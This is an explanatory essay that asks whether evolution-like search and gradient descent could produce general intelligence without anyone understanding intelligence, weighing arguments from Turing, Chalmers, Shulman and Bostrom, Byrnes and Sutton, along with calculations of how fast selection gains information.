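# Could evolution-like trial and error produce general intelligence without anyone understanding intelligence?

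## The argument from evolution and the terms it uses

The argument from evolution holds that people can build artificial intelligence (AI) that matches human intelligence, because natural selection produced human minds without foresight or understanding. Some supporters go further and infer that search and training would be enough, so nobody would first have to find out how intelligence works. Opponents reply that the comparison leaves out the main source of the brain's abilities, which is the hundreds of millions of years in which animals had to survive on a small supply of energy. They argue that machine learning has nothing comparable.

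### Selection in nature and in computers

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* examines. Individuals in a population differ (variation), offspring tend to resemble their parents (inheritance), and some variants leave more offspring than others (differential reproduction). In one of Darwin's examples, wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they leave more cubs, which inherit their long legs. After enough generations, long legs are common. Many rounds of the same process, each adding a small improvement, can turn a light-sensitive patch into an eye.

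A population can meet these conditions and still not change, as the philosopher Samir Okasha has pointed out. For example, long legs fail to spread among wolves if the long-legged wolves with many cubs happen to have short-legged ones, while those whose cubs inherit their long legs have few. For the present question, though, it matters more that the conditions require no goal, designer or DNA. This is why *Digital Genesis* (Taylor, Dorin and Korb, 2015) can say that Darwin's logic seems to apply to any system with the three features, including a computer program. The conditions do not require intelligence either. Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and for most organisms that has not been a large brain.

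An evolutionary algorithm is a program that deliberately sets up the three conditions. It keeps a population of candidates (designs, sets of numbers, other programs), scores each one, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats. The search is blind in the sense that the program doesn't predict which changes will help. A candidate's score is its fitness. A programmer chooses the scoring rule, whereas a wolf's fitness in nature is its expected number of offspring.

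Most current AI relies on another kind of search. An artificial neural network consists of simple connected units. Each unit adds up its inputs, weighted by connection strength, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, stress that such a unit has little in common with a living nerve cell. The connection strengths are the network's parameters, and a large model has billions of them.

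Training means finding parameters that make the outputs good, usually by gradient descent. Take a toy network that multiplies its input by a single parameter, currently 3. Given the input 2 it outputs 6, but the right answer is 10, so the squared error is 16. Calculus gives the slope of the error as −16, so raising the parameter will lower the error. Raising it by 0.05 times the size of the slope takes it to 3.8, and the squared error falls to 5.76. An evolutionary algorithm would instead make a few copies with random settings, say 2.7, 3.1 and 3.4, test each, and keep the best, 3.4. The advantage of calculating the slope is slight with one parameter but enormous with billions, because a single calculation gives the direction for all of them at once.

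Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, acquire much of their ability in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. In this stage, gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters so that it better predicts the next piece of text in a vast collection written mostly by people. The programmer does not need to know what the finished parameters mean, which is also true of an evolutionary algorithm. For this reason, people cite trained networks in arguments about evolution, even though the networks did not evolve.

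### What counts as general intelligence

From here on, "general intelligence" means the ability to learn and solve problems across most domains that humans can handle, including unfamiliar ones. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) notes that many researchers accept a single general factor behind human cognitive abilities, while others hold that no one property deserves the name, or that a measure that works for humans may not apply to machines. Chalmers avoids this dispute by discussing particular capacities, such as programming ability, and asking which of them increase together.

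Another disagreement is whether to measure intelligence by what a system can do or by how it learns. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, use performance, defining a human-level system as one that matches or exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest. *Creating Intelligence* (2026) rejects such standards as arbitrary, arguing that children have the same general intelligence as adults and have merely seen less data. It proposes the speed of acquiring a new skill as a better measure. A system that has absorbed most of what people have written might perform well but learn poorly from a few examples. The choice of measure therefore matters here, because much of the case against the argument from evolution concerns learning when data and energy are scarce.

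### From the child machine to a two-premise argument

Researchers have compared building a mind with evolving one since the field of artificial intelligence began. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) asked how anyone might program a computer to pass for a person in written conversation. He guessed that this would take no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. About sixty people working at his own rate, a thousand digits of program a day, could fill that storage in fifty years if they discarded nothing. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed programming a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

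Turing did not expect anyone to get the child machine right at the first attempt. The experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. Turing compared this process with evolution, matching the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in the machine to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because survival of the fittest is a slow way of measuring advantages, and because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that will cure it, instead of waiting for a random change to do so.

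So Turing's search was guided in part by whatever the experimenter understood. Yet Turing also expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". His own experiments provide little evidence either way. He taught one child machine a few things, but admitted that his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

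The roboticist Hans Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, made the comparison into an argument. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people achieved it, and within a few decades aircraft had far surpassed them. He thought intelligence would follow the same course, especially because he believed it had evolved independently in vertebrates and in molluscs such as the octopus. The analogy relies on the general principle that if something evolved naturally, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly difficult. Moravec also asserted that nature should not contain devices too difficult for human technology to build. That is surely too strong, since no one in 1978 could build a bacterium from its chemicals.

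He also argued from flight that AI researchers lacked fast enough computers, just as early aviators had lacked engines with enough power for their weight. With faster computers, he thought, researchers could try out crude designs and refine them later. An early reader disagreed in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), a note in a computer file marked with the initials JMC (probably the AI pioneer John McCarthy). The reader doubted that the ideas of the day would suffice even with a billion times the processing power, and suspected that existing computers could already reach human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough. On this view, researchers lacked understanding, and more hardware could not make up for that.

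Another objection to the analogy is that birds took so long to evolve. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* imagines a sceptic who argues that evolution needed billions of generations of billions of individuals to produce birds, so engineers might also have to breed aircraft, adjusting the blueprints after each generation of crashes. Engineers did not have to do this, and the essay uses data on engines to argue that the date when engines matched bird muscle was a good guide to when flight would arrive. However, flight is only one case, and it was chosen with hindsight.

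Chalmers stated the argument as two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence. The second is that if evolution produced it, people can produce it before long, meaning within centuries. The reasoning behind the second premise is that evolution had no intelligence to guide it, so people, who have some, should be able to do the job much faster. Chalmers claimed only a prima facie case and listed ways to resist it. Evolution might have had supernatural help, depended on a non-mechanical process, had an enormous amount of luck, or needed a history too complex for anyone to duplicate.

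For clarity, he added the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so that anyone who believes in intervention or extraordinary luck must now deny the premise about what evolution did. The addition does not address the complex history. The opposing argument starts from the point that a process can be entirely mechanical and still be too long and intricate to repeat.

### Two versions, premise by premise

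Shulman and Bostrom distinguish the argument from evolutionary algorithms, in which engineers copy evolution's method, from the argument from problem difficulty, in which they only take evolution's success as a reason to think they could succeed too.

| | Argument from problem difficulty | Argument from evolutionary algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 (shared) | Evolution produced human intelligence. | Evolution produced human intelligence. |
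| Premise 2 (shared) | If so, producing it is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes. | If so, producing it is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes. |
| Premise 3 (different) | If it is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers. | Before long, computers will be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the optimisation that natural selection did on the way to us. |
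| Premise 4 | If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long. | (none) |
| Conclusion | Engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long. | Running evolutionary algorithms will before long produce results comparable to some of evolution's, human-level intelligence included. |

"Non-hard" here means that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, so that most planets with life would end up with human-level intelligence. The alternative is that evolution on Earth was extremely lucky, in which case both versions of the argument fail. We cannot tell which is true from the existence of humans, because any species able to ask the question will find that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet.

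The versions differ in their third premise. The argument from problem difficulty relies on confidence in engineers, and Shulman and Bostrom observe that the grounds for this confidence have to come from outside evolutionary history. Someone optimistic enough about engineers doesn't need evidence from evolution, because they would expect engineers to solve even problems that blind search never would. The argument from evolutionary algorithms relies on computing power instead of ingenuity. In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom judged that the computing power needed to simply repeat evolution was far out of reach, unless better search methods could reduce it by a great many orders of magnitude.

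Only the argument from evolutionary algorithms is directly about trial and error without understanding. The argument from problem difficulty doesn't specify a method, so its conclusion would be just as true if engineers succeeded by coming to understand intelligence thoroughly.

Developers neither design the abilities of today's language models by hand nor rerun evolution to get them. Anyone who cites evolution as evidence that these models could become generally intelligent must therefore also assume that gradient descent on human data can find what natural selection found. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) gives this assumption some support. It speculates that very different processes may converge on the same solutions to the problems of intelligence if only a few solutions are workable. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from the website of the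 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, denies that gradient descent would give the same results as selection, even in an identical environment. However, its examples are honesty and friendship, which concern motives, and systems with different motives may still have the same abilities.

### The opposing argument

The case against has no standard formulation. Set out in the same manner, it runs as follows.

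1. The human brain acquired its abilities through a very long history of selection, in which animals had to survive on a limited supply of energy.
2. Those conditions were necessary: without them, selection would not have produced general intelligence.
3. Current machine learning has neither those conditions nor anything that does the same work.
4. Therefore the success of evolution gives little reason to expect the same success from machine learning.

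Few people dispute the first premise. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* attributes animals' ease at tasks that are hard for machines to 500 million years of trial and error. Animals are born with much of the resulting ability, because the genome directs the growth of circuits that perform complex tasks with little experience. If this is right, the newborn brain, which Turing compared to a mostly blank notebook, already contains a good deal of structure. Chiel and colleagues put the human brain's energy use at about 20 watts. They write that an organism that chronically uses more energy than it takes in suffers, and over evolutionary time its kind disappears. Moravec had similarly argued that surplus neurons are a disadvantage because they add to the metabolic load.

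The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Kucherov, Dolgikh and Podelskyi come closest to defending it in *Learning under constraints* (2026). They argue that an animal must learn with the resources it has or fail, which forces it to concentrate on what matters for survival. They roughly estimate that an infant can learn effectively from about 100 important visual impressions a day over 100 days. An artificial learner with abundant resources and no such pressure may spread its attention evenly and explore inefficiently. *Less is More* (2025) likewise attributes the brain's efficiency to the combined effect of energy limits and the struggle to survive, but offers this as a hypothesis. Kucherov and colleagues offer theoretical models of early learning. Neither paper tests whether general intelligence could arise without scarcity.

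Shulman and Bostrom draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. A better brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and in a deadly environment an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. Hardship therefore often selects against intelligence, and an engineer running an evolutionary search could leave the hardship out.

On the third premise, *Self-Concern Across Scales* (2022) observes that AI agents do not inherit mutations, age or die, and that when evolutionary algorithms simulate these things, designers have chosen what counts as fitness. The paper also concedes that a machine need not go through the exact processes that shaped living things. Something else in training might therefore have the same effect. Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, leaves open the more radical possibility that the brain's combination of robustness,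 adaptability and efficiency depends on living cells. If it does, no training regime on ordinary hardware would reproduce that combination.

Even if all three premises hold, they remove only one reason for expecting machine learning to reach general intelligence. To show that machine learning will fail, an opponent would also have to show that no other route exists, and nothing in the history of animals could establish that.

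### The questions that divide the two sides

Some of the disagreement is about evolution itself. The premise shared by both of Shulman and Bostrom's versions of the argument depends on how efficiently selection searches, whether intelligence evolved once or many times, and how much luck was involved. The opposing argument depends on whether danger and limited energy pushed animals towards intelligence or mostly held them back.

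The remaining questions are about machines. One is whether engineers can do without a theory of intelligence when they still have to choose what to reward and what to train on. Another is whether the data, objectives and hardware limits of machine learning can substitute for the pressures that animals faced. The argument from evolutionary algorithms also requires an estimate of how much computation it would take to rerun evolution, and some evidence that evolution inside computers keeps producing new abilities when given more time and computing power.

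## Whether people must understand intelligence to build it

Whether people must understand intelligence to build it depends on what "understanding" means, and people in this debate use the word in three ways. The first is a general theory that explains why some systems are intelligent and others are not. The second is a readable, part-by-part account of how a particular mind works. The third is a recipe, a procedure that reliably produces an intelligent system.

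Someone can have one of these without the others. Bakers made good bread for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast is alive, so they had a recipe without a theory. The engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a complete account of their machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, point out in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* that these engineers could have explained what every number in it meant. But they still had no recipe for a machine that could hold a conversation.

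Developers of language models are in the opposite position. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that the training code is ordinary, readable software, but the huge array of numbers it adjusts is unreadable. They think this is why some engineers are indignant when told that nobody understands AI. The engineers think the claim refers to the training process, which they know a good deal about.

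Natural selection produces working designs without any theory of how they work. For example, the larva of the caddis fly has a food sieve designed much like a lobster trap. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2009), in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, observes that there are good reasons for the sieve's features, but neither the larva's brain nor the process that shaped the sieve represents those reasons.

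The human genome is the nearest thing in nature to a recipe for general intelligence. Together with an egg cell, a womb and years of care, it reliably produces a brain capable of it. Natural selection took many generations to arrive at that genome, and nobody knows whether the same process would produce intelligence a second time. An engineer could therefore try to replace the genome by writing a program that learns as a child does, as Turing tried to do with his child machine, or try to replace the whole process that led to the genome.

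### Competence without comprehension

In *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, Yudkowsky and Soares give two reasons for thinking that people don't need to understand intelligence to build it. Gradient descent produced AI's recent successes without anyone understanding intelligence, and natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything. They leave open whether understanding would help. In a passage from their book, reprinted in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, they write that engineers failed at crafting an AI but succeeded at growing one.

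Evolution produced intelligence without understanding it, and this one counterexample is enough to show that understanding isn't necessary in principle. It doesn't show how long building intelligence would take without understanding. People who don't have hundreds of millions of years may still need to understand intelligence to build it.

Dennett traces the idea to an early critic of Darwin, Robert MacKenzie, who complained in 1868 that on Darwin's theory one could make a perfect machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thinks MacKenzie described the theory correctly and was wrong only to find it absurd. He credits Turing with a similar discovery. Before electronic computers, offices employed people to calculate, and those people knew what arithmetic was. Turing showed that this knowledge was unnecessary, because a machine could do the same work by following simple steps. Dennett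 describes both discoveries as "competence without comprehension". For example, a cuckoo chick gets more food by pushing its host's eggs out of the nest, but it doesn't need to know why this helps.

The phrase can describe the maker or the thing made, but only the maker's lack of understanding matters here. Dennett allows that the product may come to understand. He writes that insisting a machine has no comprehension at all becomes less persuasive as its competence grows, and he told Big Think that comprehension is an effect of many competences rather than a separate source of them. Humans, for example, can understand things even though the process that produced them involved no understanding.

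Dennett also gives comprehension a large role once it exists. Language and culture let people pick up abilities that others worked out, without repeating the trial and error. He mentions tobacco plants that glow because they carry firefly genes, and says such plants had no chance of arising without human help. So by his own account, understanding makes possible some designs that blind search would never find.

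Yudkowsky and Soares don't think intelligence is beyond understanding either. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* they argue that it must have general principles, because roughly the same genes let people chip handaxes and build nuclear reactors, with no special brain area for reactors. They add that parts of a theory already exist, such as the principle of minimum message length. This principle makes precise the idea that simpler explanations are better by defining the best hypothesis as the one that allows the shortest combined description of itself and the data. *Understanding AI* is more doubtful about complex systems in general, and suggests that people may never fully understand some of them, including living organisms. However clever people were, they would have to keep running experiments on those systems.

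### Breeding, steam and flight

Human toolmaking is another precedent besides evolution. In *AI May Be Smarter Than We Think*, Nathan Gardels quotes the writer Jacob Browning's view that trial and error advanced human tools far more than conscious deliberation did. Three technologies support his view to different degrees.

Farmers bred cattle, dogs and wheat for thousands of years before Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in 1866, and biologists overlooked those until 1900. Breeders had no correct theory of heredity and did not know how a cow's body makes milk, but they knew to breed from the best animals. This is probably the closest historical parallel to training a neural network. In the discussion of *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, one participant groups trained models with plant varieties and most drugs, as artefacts whose behaviour nobody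 can readily explain, unlike planes and bridges. But a breeder starts with an animal that already walks, sees and digests, so breeding shows that people can improve a working system without understanding it, which is easier than producing one.

The builders of early steam engines had no general theory of heat engines, but they knew what every valve was for. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines from 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first such theory in 1824. In the 1760s, while repairing a model of Newcomen's engine, James Watt worked out that it wasted most of its steam because each stroke heated and then cooled the same cylinder. He moved the cooling to a separate vessel. Random changes to the engine would have been a poor substitute for his correct understanding of the fault.

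The Wright brothers studied birds and built gliders. When their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated, they built a wind tunnel, measured the forces on well over a hundred small wing shapes, and used the results to design their later aircraft. This was trial and error, but they tested wings separately and learned how each property of a wing affected lift. So although Moravec used flight to argue that engineers can match nature, it doesn't support the idea that they can do so without understanding what they are building.

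None of these makers needed a finished theory. But the inventors of the engine and the aeroplane, the two new kinds of machine among these inventions, knew what each part did. Language models would be an exception.

### Byrnes's objection: the genome is like code

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes treats the Wright brothers as typical inventors. His *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* argues that engineers will write the learning algorithm for artificial general intelligence (AGI) themselves and use automated search only to tune it. The analogy he rejects has three parts, and he expects AGI to lack at least one of them. First, an automated search, such as evolution or gradient descent, finds another algorithm. Second, the search does most of the design work, so the programmers have no idea how the resulting algorithm learns. Third, that algorithm is intelligent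 by itself once the search has stopped, just as a person can answer a hard question without further evolution.

His own analogy matches the genome with the code that engineers write:

| In humans | Counterpart in the analogy Byrnes rejects | Counterpart in Byrnes's analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training | Engineers writing and revising code |
| Genome | The model's parameters | The training code |
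| Learning within a lifetime | Whatever the finished model works out while in use | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The finished model's behaviour | The finished model's behaviour |

He argues partly from history. Engineers who copied nature did not rerun evolution, and people wrote every well-known learning algorithm. He also thinks it makes sense for people to write the learning algorithms and leave other algorithms to automated search. Search is good at producing algorithms that need little computation to run but are too complicated to write by hand. One example is a program that recognises trucks in photographs, which can run thousands of times a second and has to capture many details of shape and colour. A learning algorithm may take a supercomputer weeks to run, but it works by a few simple principles that people can write down.

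Such a search would also be slow, because it has to give a learner that starts with no knowledge time to learn before judging it. Byrnes guesses that an early system would need at least weeks or months, and perhaps over a year, to build a common-sense picture of the world. At a month per trial, ten years would allow only 120 rounds of improvement, however many candidates ran side by side. He concludes that the search could gather perhaps dozens of bits of information, enough to adjust some settings but far too little to design a learner. Programmers would inspect each result and form hypotheses, as Turing expected his experimenter to do, instead of waiting for the search to finish. They could save time by passing knowledge from one version to the next, but then they would have to design the structure that stores the knowledge, which would make them the main designers again.

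A search could instead produce a system that starts out knowing a great deal and can keep learning by itself. Byrnes admits that his argument is weakest here, but he sees two difficulties. First, the more a system already knows, the less its training rewards it for being able to learn. Evolution avoided this because the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, too little to store what an adult knows, so people have to learn it. Second, engineers would write one mechanism that builds knowledge during training, and the search would have to find a different one that does the same job during use.

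Finally, Byrnes expects a learner that nobody understands to run slowly. If a network made mostly of multiplications needs to sort a list, training may find a clumsy way to sort by multiplying. A programmer who knew that the system needed to sort would use the computer's fast built-in operations. Byrnes thinks the difference in speed could reach many orders of magnitude.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* adds an economic reason for doubting the analogy. For a given amount of computation, the most effective known way to get a capable model is to train a single large one, guided by scaling laws, instead of dividing the computation among millions of small variants. Scaling laws are measured relationships between a model's performance and its size and training data. Like the Wright brothers' wind-tunnel tables, they guide the design without fully explaining why it works.

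### How far search can replace design

People who doubt that progress in AI depends on human insight usually cite *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019). Sutton argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power beat methods that relied on human knowledge of the subject. In chess, massive search defeated Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. The same happened in Go some 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and simple solid shapes. Sutton advised researchers to build in only "meta-methods",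 which can discover the complexity of the world on their own.

Sutton's examples are strong evidence that builders do not need a theory of how people think, since the researchers who had one were repeatedly outperformed. They are much weaker evidence against Byrnes, who replies that a human wrote the learning algorithm in every one of Sutton's successes. Byrnes seems right, because even if researchers follow Sutton's advice to stop programming their knowledge of the world into machines, somebody still has to write the meta-methods.

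Commenters on Byrnes's essay gave the more serious reply, pointing to GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 could often do an unfamiliar task after being given a few examples in its input, with no change to its parameters. It could also read an article and answer questions about it. Gradient descent found this way of learning while adjusting the model to predict text, without anyone having written a procedure for it. Search has therefore already produced a learning algorithm of some kind, which its makers did not understand.

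Byrnes answered that this kind of learning only recombines what the model already knows. Someone who has never seen a hat made of bananas will understand one immediately, but nobody learns linear algebra that way, because each new concept rests on others that are also new. He thinks learning of that sort requires lasting changes to a brain's synapses or a model's parameters. A commenter objected that a model could write what it learns to an external memory, and doubted that people without pen and paper would meet Byrnes's standard either. They agreed that their dispute depends on whether an AGI could work reasonably well without changing its own parameters after training. If it could, gradient descent might find most of what makes it intelligent, much as evolution did. Otherwise, an engineer would probably have to write the missing mechanism, although another commenter expected training to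 discover that too.

Other commenters disputed the difficulties. One expected the slowdown to be well under tenfold if engineers chose a network design that suited the hardware. The same commenter thought slow progress in automating the design of learners might raise the computation required from around 10^28 to around 10^33 operations, but did not conclude that it would never happen. Another cited a 2021 experiment by Co-Reyes and colleagues in which an automated search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, an established method that corrects earlier predictions using later ones. Byrnes objected that the search supplied at most 104 bits by his count, added to what he guessed were thousands of lines of human code, and that the experimenters had made sure the known method was among the options.

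Byrnes's claim that people wrote the learning algorithms is well supported, but his claim that they understood them is less convincing. Awni Hannun writes in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021) that researchers typically don't know why one network architecture is more accurate than another. Hannun sees something like evolution in the research itself, since some architectures and training methods persist from paper to paper. On this view, human design is partly slow trial and error, though researchers still choose what to try, which natural selection could not do.

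### What developers supply and what they cannot explain

The developers of a language model make at least four kinds of choice.

- Architecture: how the units connect. Most current models use some form of the transformer, which a handful of people at Google invented. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?* that today's AIs would not exist without it.
- Objective: what counts as success. In pretraining this is predicting the next piece of text, and in later stages it may be a score for a good answer or a completed task.
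- Data: which text, images or computer code the model learns from.
- Curriculum: the order of training, usually broad pretraining first and narrower tasks afterwards.

They also choose the training algorithm, and often tune it on small models before a large run. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, compares such choices to a gardener's choice of species, water, sunlight and trellis. The choices determine roughly what grows, but the mechanisms inside the model emerge during training, and developers understand them poorly. The Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg made a similar comparison in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), asking how someone who had only watered and weeded a tomato plant could know how it works.

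Amodei wrote in 2025 that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chooses certain words or why it sometimes makes a mistake. OpenAI's researchers admitted much the same in a statement that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reprinted.

Developers can explain some of how their models work. Anthropic's researchers found more than 30 million recognisable concepts inside one medium-sized model, although Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion. They also traced some of the steps a model takes from Dallas to Texas to Austin when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how the research lab Transluce investigated why a model answered that 9.11 was larger than 9.9. The lab found that activity associated with dates and Bible verses was involved, and suppressing it corrected the answer. The introduction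 to Robert Wiblin's July 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads this kind of research at Google DeepMind, suggests that identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would already be useful. In all these cases, researchers could only partly explain what a model did, and only after it had been built, so developers clearly didn't need a readable account to build it.

Language models now hold conversations as no earlier AI could, plan rhymes ahead when they write poetry, and work on tasks autonomously alongside other AI agents. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that the model could qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Axios also reported that AI companies still do not know exactly how their newest models think. Brockman's opinion carries limited weight on its own because his company sells the model, but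 it is now reasonable to ask whether a system built without a theory of intelligence has general intelligence.

Researchers disagree about the answer partly because some judge general intelligence by performance and others by the speed of learning. Someone who shares Byrnes's view will also ask whether a model can keep accumulating knowledge after training ends. The newsletter Theories of Intelligence describes a talk whose speaker argued that nobody needs a precise definition to see that the models are improving, just as nobody needed one to see that aircraft were. The speaker is right about improvement, but there is no test of whether a mind is general as plain as seeing whether the Wright brothers' machine had left the ground.

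Whatever the answer to that question, these models are stronger evidence that builders don't need a theory of intelligence than that blind search is enough. Gradient descent is not blind, and most of the training data came from people, who already had general intelligence.

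## How selection searches, and what limits its speed

Selection filters changes but does not determine which ones occur. The survivors of one round become the starting point for the next, so small gains accumulate, and a population can reach results that random guessing would almost never find. This works only if the intermediate steps also bring some benefit.

### Matching a 100-bit target

Suppose a program has to find a secret string of 100 ones and zeros. There are 2^100 possible strings, about 1.3 × 10^30, and random guessing takes about that many tries on average. At a billion guesses a second, this would take about 40 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

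Now let the program keep one string and score it by how many bits match the target. In each trial it copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with a probability of 1 in 100, and keeps the copy if it scores no worse than the original. It needs only about 1,250 trials, although the score doesn't show which bits are wrong.

The figure comes from adding up waiting times. When k bits are wrong, the chance that a trial flips exactly one of them and leaves the other 99 bits alone is about k/(100e), where e is roughly 2.718. The expected wait for an improvement is therefore about 272/k trials. With 50 wrong bits, the usual number in a random string, that is five or six trials, while correcting the last wrong bit takes about 272. For a string of n bits the waits add up to roughly e·n·ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm. (The true average is a little lower, partly because a lucky trial can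 correct two bits at once.)

If only the scoring changes, so that a perfect match scores 1 and every other string scores 0, selection loses its advantage over guessing. The program copies, flips and selects as before, but a string with 99 correct bits now scores the same as one with 50. The program therefore accepts every change and moves at random until it happens to hit the target, which again takes on the order of 2^100 trials.

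Most real problems lie between these extremes. Crutchfield and van Nimwegen (1999), in *The Evolutionary Unfolding of Complexity*, simulated a population of 250 strings of 30 bits, each divided into three blocks of ten. A string's fitness was the number of completely correct blocks, so a block with nine correct bits added nothing. The first correct block appeared around generation 20, the second around generation 60 and the third around generation 170. By then the program had scored about 42,500 strings, out of about a billion possible.

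The average fitness hardly changed for long periods, but the population's strings kept changing in ways that didn't affect fitness, until one happened to reach what Crutchfield and van Nimwegen call a portal to a higher level. A path of improvements can therefore include flat stretches, provided they are short enough to cross by chance. That was possible here because each block had only 1,024 possible settings. Searching for a single block of 100 bits would have been as hopeless as searching with the perfect-match score.

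A search for general intelligence that rewarded only complete success would fail for the same reason. Natural selection could reward partial progress, because an animal that is slightly better at remembering where food grows may leave slightly more offspring. Shulman and Bostrom's "non-hard" premise concerns whether such small advantages led all the way from the first nervous systems to human brains, and no calculation about bit strings can settle that question.

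### How many bits a generation

The breeder's equation, R = h²S, gives the speed of selection on a trait that already varies. R is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next. S is the difference between the average of the chosen parents and the average of the whole population. The heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences whose effects simply add up, which parents reliably pass on.

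If a flock of chickens averages 2.0 kg and a farmer breeds only from birds that average 2.5 kg, S is 0.5 kg. With a heritability of 0.4, R is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 kg, so the next generation should average 2.2 kg. If the birds differed in weight only because some were fed more, the heritability would be zero and breeding from the heavy ones would not raise the average. Selection also uses up some of the variation it depends on, so the farmer cannot count on gaining another 0.2 kg in every later generation.

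Some researchers measure evolution's progress in bits of information so they can compare it with other kinds of search. One bit halves the number of possibilities. In an example from *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, two parents have 16 children, and only two survive to reproduce. Selection has cut the number to an eighth, which is three halvings, or three bits of selection pressure. The essay treats this as the speed limit on evolution.

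The physicist David MacKay showed in 1999 that the limit depends on whether the species reproduces sexually. In his model a genome has G sites, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good sites. The population doubles every generation and the fitter half survives.

Without sex, each child is a copy of one parent with some random mutations. More mutations give selection more variation, but once most sites in the genome are good, most mutations do harm. The harm grows in proportion to the number of mutations, while the useful variation grows only with the square root of that number. Past a certain point, extra mutations do more harm than good, and the population gains at most about one bit of information per generation, however long its genome is.

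With sex, each child takes about half its sites from each of two parents. This mixing, called recombination, also produces children that differ widely in fitness, but on average they are as fit as their parents. The variation grows with the length of the genome, G, so the population can gain on the order of √G bits per generation. For a random starting population with 10,000 sites per genome, MacKay's equations give about 250 generations to make every site good, an average of 40 bits per generation. At one bit per generation, it would take 10,000 generations.

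Killing half the population can add 40 bits because selection involves a choice about every individual, and recombination brings improvements from separate lineages together in the same descendants. In a species without sex, nearly all of those choices are eventually wasted, because one lineage displaces the others along with whatever good mutations they had. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* places MacKay's result in a longer line of work, starting with the geneticist Motoo Kimura, that treats selection as a way of acquiring information about the environment.

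MacKay's assumptions favor selection. Every site counts equally and independently, the environment never changes, the fittest always survive, and the population is large enough that good variants aren't lost by chance. The model also shuffles every site, whereas real chromosomes pass on long stretches of DNA together. Most importantly, it defines fitness as the number of good sites, which is the easy version of the 100-bit target. The bounds therefore show how fast selection can climb a smooth path, but not whether such a path exists.

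*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) proves a more general bound on the information a population can gain per generation. It also shows that selection gains and keeps information most efficiently when it acts weakly on each site. This condition fits traits that depend on many genes of small effect, which genetic studies have found to be common.

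Keeping information also takes selection, because mutation constantly damages it. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* gives Yudkowsky's estimate of how much information a mammal's genome can maintain. Mammals miscopy about one DNA base in 100 million each generation. If selection can supply only about one bit per generation to remove these errors, it can protect about 100 million meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes. The estimate depends on the one-bit figure, so MacKay's result for sexual species would raise it, perhaps greatly.

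Even so, the estimate suggests that the slowness of selection is less of an obstacle than it first appears. At one bit per generation, 100 million generations could supply 12.5 megabytes. That is tiny compared with the billions of parameters in a language model, but it is a lot for a recipe that leaves most of an adult's knowledge to be learned.

### One score, or a slope for every parameter

Selection acts on a single number from each animal's life, the number of offspring it left. If an animal left four, we can't tell from that number whether good eyesight, caution or luck made the difference. Gradient descent, by contrast, uses a slope for every parameter, and calculating all the slopes takes roughly as much computation as running the network two or three more times.

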